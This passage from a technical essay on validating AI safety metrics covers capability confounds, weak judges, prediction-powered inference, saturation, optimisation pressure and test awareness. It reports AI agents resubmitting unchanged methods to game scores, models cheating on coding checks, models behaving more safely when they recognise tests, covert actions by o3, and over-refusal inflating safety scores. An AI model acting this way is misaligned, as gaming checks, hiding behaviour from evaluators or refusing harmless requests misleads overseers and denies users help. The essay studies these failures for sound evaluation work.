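*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The correlation between its safety scores and the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which are based on human votes, was about 0.10, so the ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this kind of safety. This is a good reason not to use LMArena ratings as a safety measure. The result doesn't establish how voters treat refusals, because the ratings depend on all the conversations that people bring to the site.

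Replacing preference with a simple count of refusals creates the opposite error. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests strongly tended to score worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models answer harmless ones. In the item-level analysis, treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities produced a gain of 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts.

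A safety metric should therefore include both the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a model that answers everything gets the reverse. Averaging the two rates gives both models 50%, although they fail in opposite ways.

To test whether a metric measures safety or preference, the team needs prompts on which the two conflict, including harmful requests where the unsafe response is more detailed and better written, and harmless requests where a refusal is polite but useless. A metric that scores the refusal higher in both cases is measuring caution. If it scores the detailed answer higher in both, it is still measuring preference, and the transfer claim fails.

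### Separating safety from capability

The other likely alternative is that the metric measures capability, meaning general knowledge and reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To detect this, the paper took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the weighted combination along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. The paper then calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

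Two widely used measures of human preference are closely correlated with capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, where language models judge the answers, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people do. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.40 as low. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score on MT-Bench by training a larger model, without working specifically on safety. Anyone who turns a preference metric into a safety metric needs to show that the new metric doesn't also depend on capability.

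Later studies suggest that the relation between safety and capability depends on the kind of safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics and bias often agree with capability benchmarks more than with each other. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse on them. Wang and colleagues likewise found a correlation of -0.44 across 21 models between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios.

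The choice of score can change the answer even when the responses stay the same. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 on the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, so a small sample can also mislead.

Two safety measures can agree simply because both follow capability. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement would remain among equally capable models. If $X$ is the new metric, $Y$ an independent safety measure and $C$ a capability score, it is

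$$r_{XY \cdot C} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XC}\,r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{YC}^2)}}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.7 with capability, the partial correlation is 0.02. Nearly all the agreement would be due to capability, so it would be little evidence that either metric measures safety. A preference score can replace $C$ in the same formula. But the adjustment is only as good as the measure of capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and they caution that neither measures planning or tool use.

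Reading the test items can show why a benchmark's scores rise with capability. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly about what the text supports. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agrees more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which fits the second explanation. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

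Ren and colleagues take a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. This can be too strict, because some kinds of safety improve with capability. They note that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, though they could do more harm if someone malicious used them. A valid measure of accidental errors should therefore correlate with capability to some extent, and adjusting for capability would remove part of what it is meant to measure.

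A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a metric is good, either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers would also have a low correlation. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is about 0.12, calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues report for 18 models. The safety score could be independent of capability, or stronger models could refuse more harmful tasks but complete more of those they attempt, so that the two effects cancel out.

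Comparing versions of the same model with and without safety training helps to resolve both cases. If a metric reliably distinguishes such versions, its correlation with capability across other models is not a strong objection. If it distinguishes large models from small ones but not the version with safety training from the one without, evaluators should reject it as a measure of what safety training changes, however well it agrees with other benchmarks.

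## Whether a metric holds for stronger models and under optimisation

PrefHit is scalable by Yang and colleagues' definition, because it can still be calculated when someone upgrades a model, adds models or lengthens the list of candidate answers. But a metric that can still be calculated can stop tracking the target property. This can happen when models become better than the judge or the reference answers, or when developers start training models to raise their scores.

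Yang and colleagues conclude from their main results that larger models are better aligned. In the Qwen2 family, PrefHit@1 does rise with size, from 0.279 at 7 billion parameters to 0.309 at 57 billion and 0.321 at 72 billion. But the total rise is 4.2 points, about one standard error on 276 questions, while the reward model's score for the same three models goes from 0.16 to 0.69. If PrefHit changes this little over a tenfold increase in size, distinguishing two successive versions of a strong model would require a much larger test.

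An upgrade can also undo alignment that an earlier test found. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) broke a model's safety training, even when the new data were harmless. Their own theory predicts that a model rebounds more strongly when the data that aligned it were less varied. In their experiments, later training reversed alignment, and models that had lost it regained it faster than they had first learned it. Two versions with the same score can therefore react differently to the next round of training. A score describes only the version tested, so the team has to measure again after every upgrade.

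### A judge that is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ask what a cheap judge can contribute when the model under test may be better than the judge. Each response has a true score of 1 or 0, for right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. Finding the true score takes an expensive human label, while the judge provides a cheap score that may be wrong. If $b$ is the model's true pass rate, $p$ the share of good responses that the judge passes and $q$ the share of bad ones that it fails, the judge's bias is

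$$(1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

This bias is the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. A constant bias would not change how models rank, but this one depends on $b$, and $p$ and $q$ can also differ between models.

In an extreme case the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and then marks other models by its own answers. Suppose also that those models are right wherever the judge is right:

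| Model | Correct answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 80 | 100 |
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 80 |

When a judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model loses a point on every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. In practice, rankings rarely reverse completely, because models also make mistakes that the judge doesn't. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the key for MMLU, the order of the ten leading models changed a great deal.

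A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the true scores 85% of the time, it could overrate one model by as much as 15 points and underrate another by as much as 15, so without further assumptions only a true gap of more than 30 points guarantees the right order. To guarantee the order of two models that differ by two points, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both. This is a worst case, and the judge's biases will often be similar for similar models, but nobody knows how similar until people have labelled some responses from each.

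### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses those labels to correct the judge. People label $n$ responses, and the judge scores the same $n$ and a much larger number $N$ of others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the judge's score and $s$ the human label. The first term is the judge's pass rate on the large sample, and the second is the average correction that people made on the small one.

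Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 responses, and people and the judge both score another 200:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 162 | 6 |
| Person: fail | 18 | 14 |

People passed 168 of the 200 (84%), and the judge passed 180 (90%). The judge's pass rate is therefore about six points too high, and correcting its 88% on the 10,000 gives 88 − 6 = 82%. This is lower than the 84% from the human labels alone because the judge passed a larger share of the 200 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the small sample was slightly better than average.

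The correction removes the bias, but the gain in precision is small. The standard error is 2.6 points with the human labels alone and 2.4 with PPI. With a less accurate judge, PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone, so a refined version takes a weighted average of the two estimates. Here the best weight on PPI is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 82.8% with a standard error of just under 2.3 points. About 262 human labels alone would be as precise, so the 10,000 verdicts added as much precision as 62 more labels would. At the prices given earlier, those verdicts would cost between \$3 and \$450, and 62 labels would cost \$5 from crowdworkers or about \$1,000 from lawyers.

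Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better from the same data, if it uses only the scores and not the content of the prompts. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The share of labels that a team can save is therefore $\rho^2$. Their main theorem says that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes. In that case even a free judge can't save more than half of the human labels. Roughly speaking, the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has failures, so its errors obscure the failures it is supposed to reveal.

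The condition is easy to meet in safety testing, even with a good judge. If a model is safe on 99% of prompts, and the judge catches every unsafe response but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the judge is right about 98% of the time, which is less than the model's 99% safety rate. The formula then gives a saving of only 33%.

In pairwise comparisons the theorem often doesn't apply, because a typical model wins only half its contests and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, but the formula still applies. For a model that wins half the time, a judge that is right with probability $a$ on both wins and losses has $\rho = 2a - 1$, so it must agree with people more than 85% of the time to save half of the labels. This fits the measurements on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time and the best possible gain came close to a factor of two for some models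 but never reached it.

On MMLU the gain was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama2-7B, or slightly when a judge gave probabilities instead of fixed answers and was five points more accurate than the model under test. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found gains above 50%. A 2018 study among them corrected older automatic metrics of the same family as BLEU and ROUGE and gained only about 10%. The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of models.

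This limit assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Running a program to see whether it works can be far easier than writing it, and a specialised classifier may recognise dangerous instructions that it couldn't have written. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many errors as the model, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the model's errors could in principle replace 95% of the labels.

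PPI also weakens the cost argument for automatic metrics. Because the bias can change from model to model, each new or upgraded model needs its own human sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. According to the paper, most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or use rules of thumb, such as repeating the question in different words. Reusing error rates from older models, however, assumes that the judge can spot the new model's mistakes as easily as it spotted theirs.

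Most versions of PPI assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. A tournament method like SWIM violates this assumption because it picks each opponent based on earlier contests. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for rankings built this way.

A team can also correct for a known bias without new labels, as in the adjustment for length described earlier, but this can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried it on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. After the adjustment, the judge found 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%, because the ranking treated as correct also favoured longer, more detailed answers. PPI avoids this problem because it measures the judge's total error, so nobody has to decide which features are irrelevant.

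### Ceilings

A fixed list of answers, like a judge weaker than the model, can be a poor test of stronger models. Once models write better answers than the forum's best, further improvement can lower PrefHit. A model that always copied the top forum answer would have a PrefHit@1 of 1. A better model might use a library released after the thread, and its answer could then be closest to a low-ranked one that happens to share some code. Adding better answers to the list raises the quality at which this happens, but someone has to rank the new answers, and every earlier model has to be scored again.

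Harm scores have a similar limit at the low end of the scale. Two of the three models in the SaferHit test tied at a toxicity of 0.006 with 64-token responses, so the score can't distinguish between them. The test used the Perspective API as its classifier, so any remaining harm may be mostly of a kind that the classifier misses.

To avoid such limits, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A model scoring above 0.9 would have little room to improve, while one scoring below 0.05 might lack an ability rather than be misaligned, which alignment training would not fix. A benchmark that passes this test today may fail it for the next model. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. The study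 found saturation in 54.5% of the benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% of those under two years old, so using a new benchmark offers only limited protection.

### Failures too rare to see

A safety score can reach 100% simply because the test is too small. If a failure occurs with probability $f$ on each prompt, the chance of seeing at least one in $N$ independent prompts is $1-(1-f)^N$. For this to reach 95%,

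$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

A test needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. A test with 500 prompts would miss it 95% of the time, yet a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce about 100 such failures in that day.

Finding one failure takes far fewer prompts than comparing two failure rates. Distinguishing a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts from one that fails twice in 10,000 would take about 235,000 prompts per model at the usual 80% power, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for PrefHit.

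If the judge catches only 60% of these failures, the test needs 50,000 prompts instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 30,000 prompts produce about 300 false alarms and two real catches. People can read all the flagged responses, which is far more efficient than labelling at random, but this doesn't show how many failures the judge missed. Even if they also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe, which would mean almost 300 missed failures.

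Attackers and safety researchers can find rare failures faster by deliberately searching for them. Finding a failure this way shows that it exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, because the prompts don't resemble ordinary use. Chen and colleagues list accurate estimation of very rare risks among the open research problems.

### What happens when people optimise for the score

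A metric that describes models well can stop working when developers use it to select or train them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now also use model judges' verdicts as training rewards and to filter training data, so the law applies directly to these judges.

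In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the scores from the large model rose and then fell, while those from the smaller models kept rising.

Picking the highest-scoring version of a model can inflate its score, even without further training. If a team tests 150 equally good versions on 200 prompts each, and every version has a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points. The best of the 150 results is typically about 2.6 standard errors too high, which gives the winner a measured pass rate of about 59%. Testing the winner on new prompts removes this error, but a different kind of test is needed to detect a model that has learned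 to satisfy the metric without improving on the target property.

An August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues included such tests. For each of ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and hallucination, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents had the names of three to five benchmarks but not the test items.

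For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The formula is the one used earlier to correct PrefHit for chance, with the untrained model's score replacing the chance level. On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so reaching 0.789 would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that fails to improve on even one benchmark gets zero.

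A further benchmark, which no agent had seen or optimised for, tested the same failure in a different setting, such as jailbreaks of another type. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The gains from selected methods also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result was very different. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark but only 2.0% on one of two others, and on the remaining one its method did worse than the untrained model (-11.9%). The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each with its own benchmark:

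| Benchmark optimised | Gap closed on it by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Measured safety improved greatly on the benchmark each team optimised for, but on the three benchmarks the team hadn't seen, which tested the same behaviour, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

Some of the apparent progress came from refusing more requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for whether models refuse harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed. The check required models to answer 58% of harmless requests, but the share answered fell as low as 6%. Without the check, the search would have favoured models that refuse nearly everything.

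How far up the leaderboard does a better score still mean a safer model? Chen and colleagues tested this for two failures with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. Lower ratings are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
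| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom-ranked and middle-ranked methods. The top-ranked method for deception was no better than a middle-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method made the model more deceptive than no training at all, even though its benchmark score had improved. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or that such small models can't become much safer in 30 minutes of training. They add that four methods per type of failure are too few to rule out slow but steady gains. For a team choosing among the leading methods, a new test is probably more useful than the leaderboard ranking.

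Optimisation can also damage properties that the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but with 200 to 300 items per test, this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each method passed because its drop was within the margin of error. If training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten methods would show a drop only about one time in a thousand, so the models very likely became somewhat worse at following instructions.

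The agents sometimes tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the Petri alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence than the Petri ratings in the main experiment, because the search targeted the Petri score, which no agent had optimised for in the main experiment.

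### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Suppose it behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, which happens with probability $r$, and otherwise responds unsafely with probability $u$. The measured unsafe rate is then

$$(1-r)\,u$$

If $u$ is 5% and an upgrade raises $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the measured rate falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, although users would see no difference. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the model recognises those too.

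In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training had reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as hiding relevant information from the user, from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

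Awareness of being tested can also increase as a side effect of optimisation, since a model that learns to recognise tests will score better on them. In their trials with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased this awareness. This check can only detect awareness that shows in what the model writes. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that claims about awareness should state the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring procedure, because a rate from one set of scenarios may not hold in another.

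### When scoring cheats decides the result

Some models exploit a test instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the visible checks without solving the problem. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the attempt, and this decision can greatly change the result. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

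The largest figure for the same model is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting cheats as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. It understates the model's ability if the model could also have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes overstates its ability if it couldn't. Leaving out these attempts can also bias the estimate, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining sample would then be too easy.

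METR's estimate measures capability, but the choice of how to count cheating also affects alignment metrics. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, 30 of them by cheating. A metric that counts all completed tasks gives it 90%, and one that counts only honest completions gives it 60%. If an upgrade raises completed tasks to 95 and cheats to 50, the first score rises to 95% while the second falls to 45%. The evaluator should decide how to count cheating before the test and report the number of cheats separately, since cheating is part of the behaviour that an alignment metric tests.
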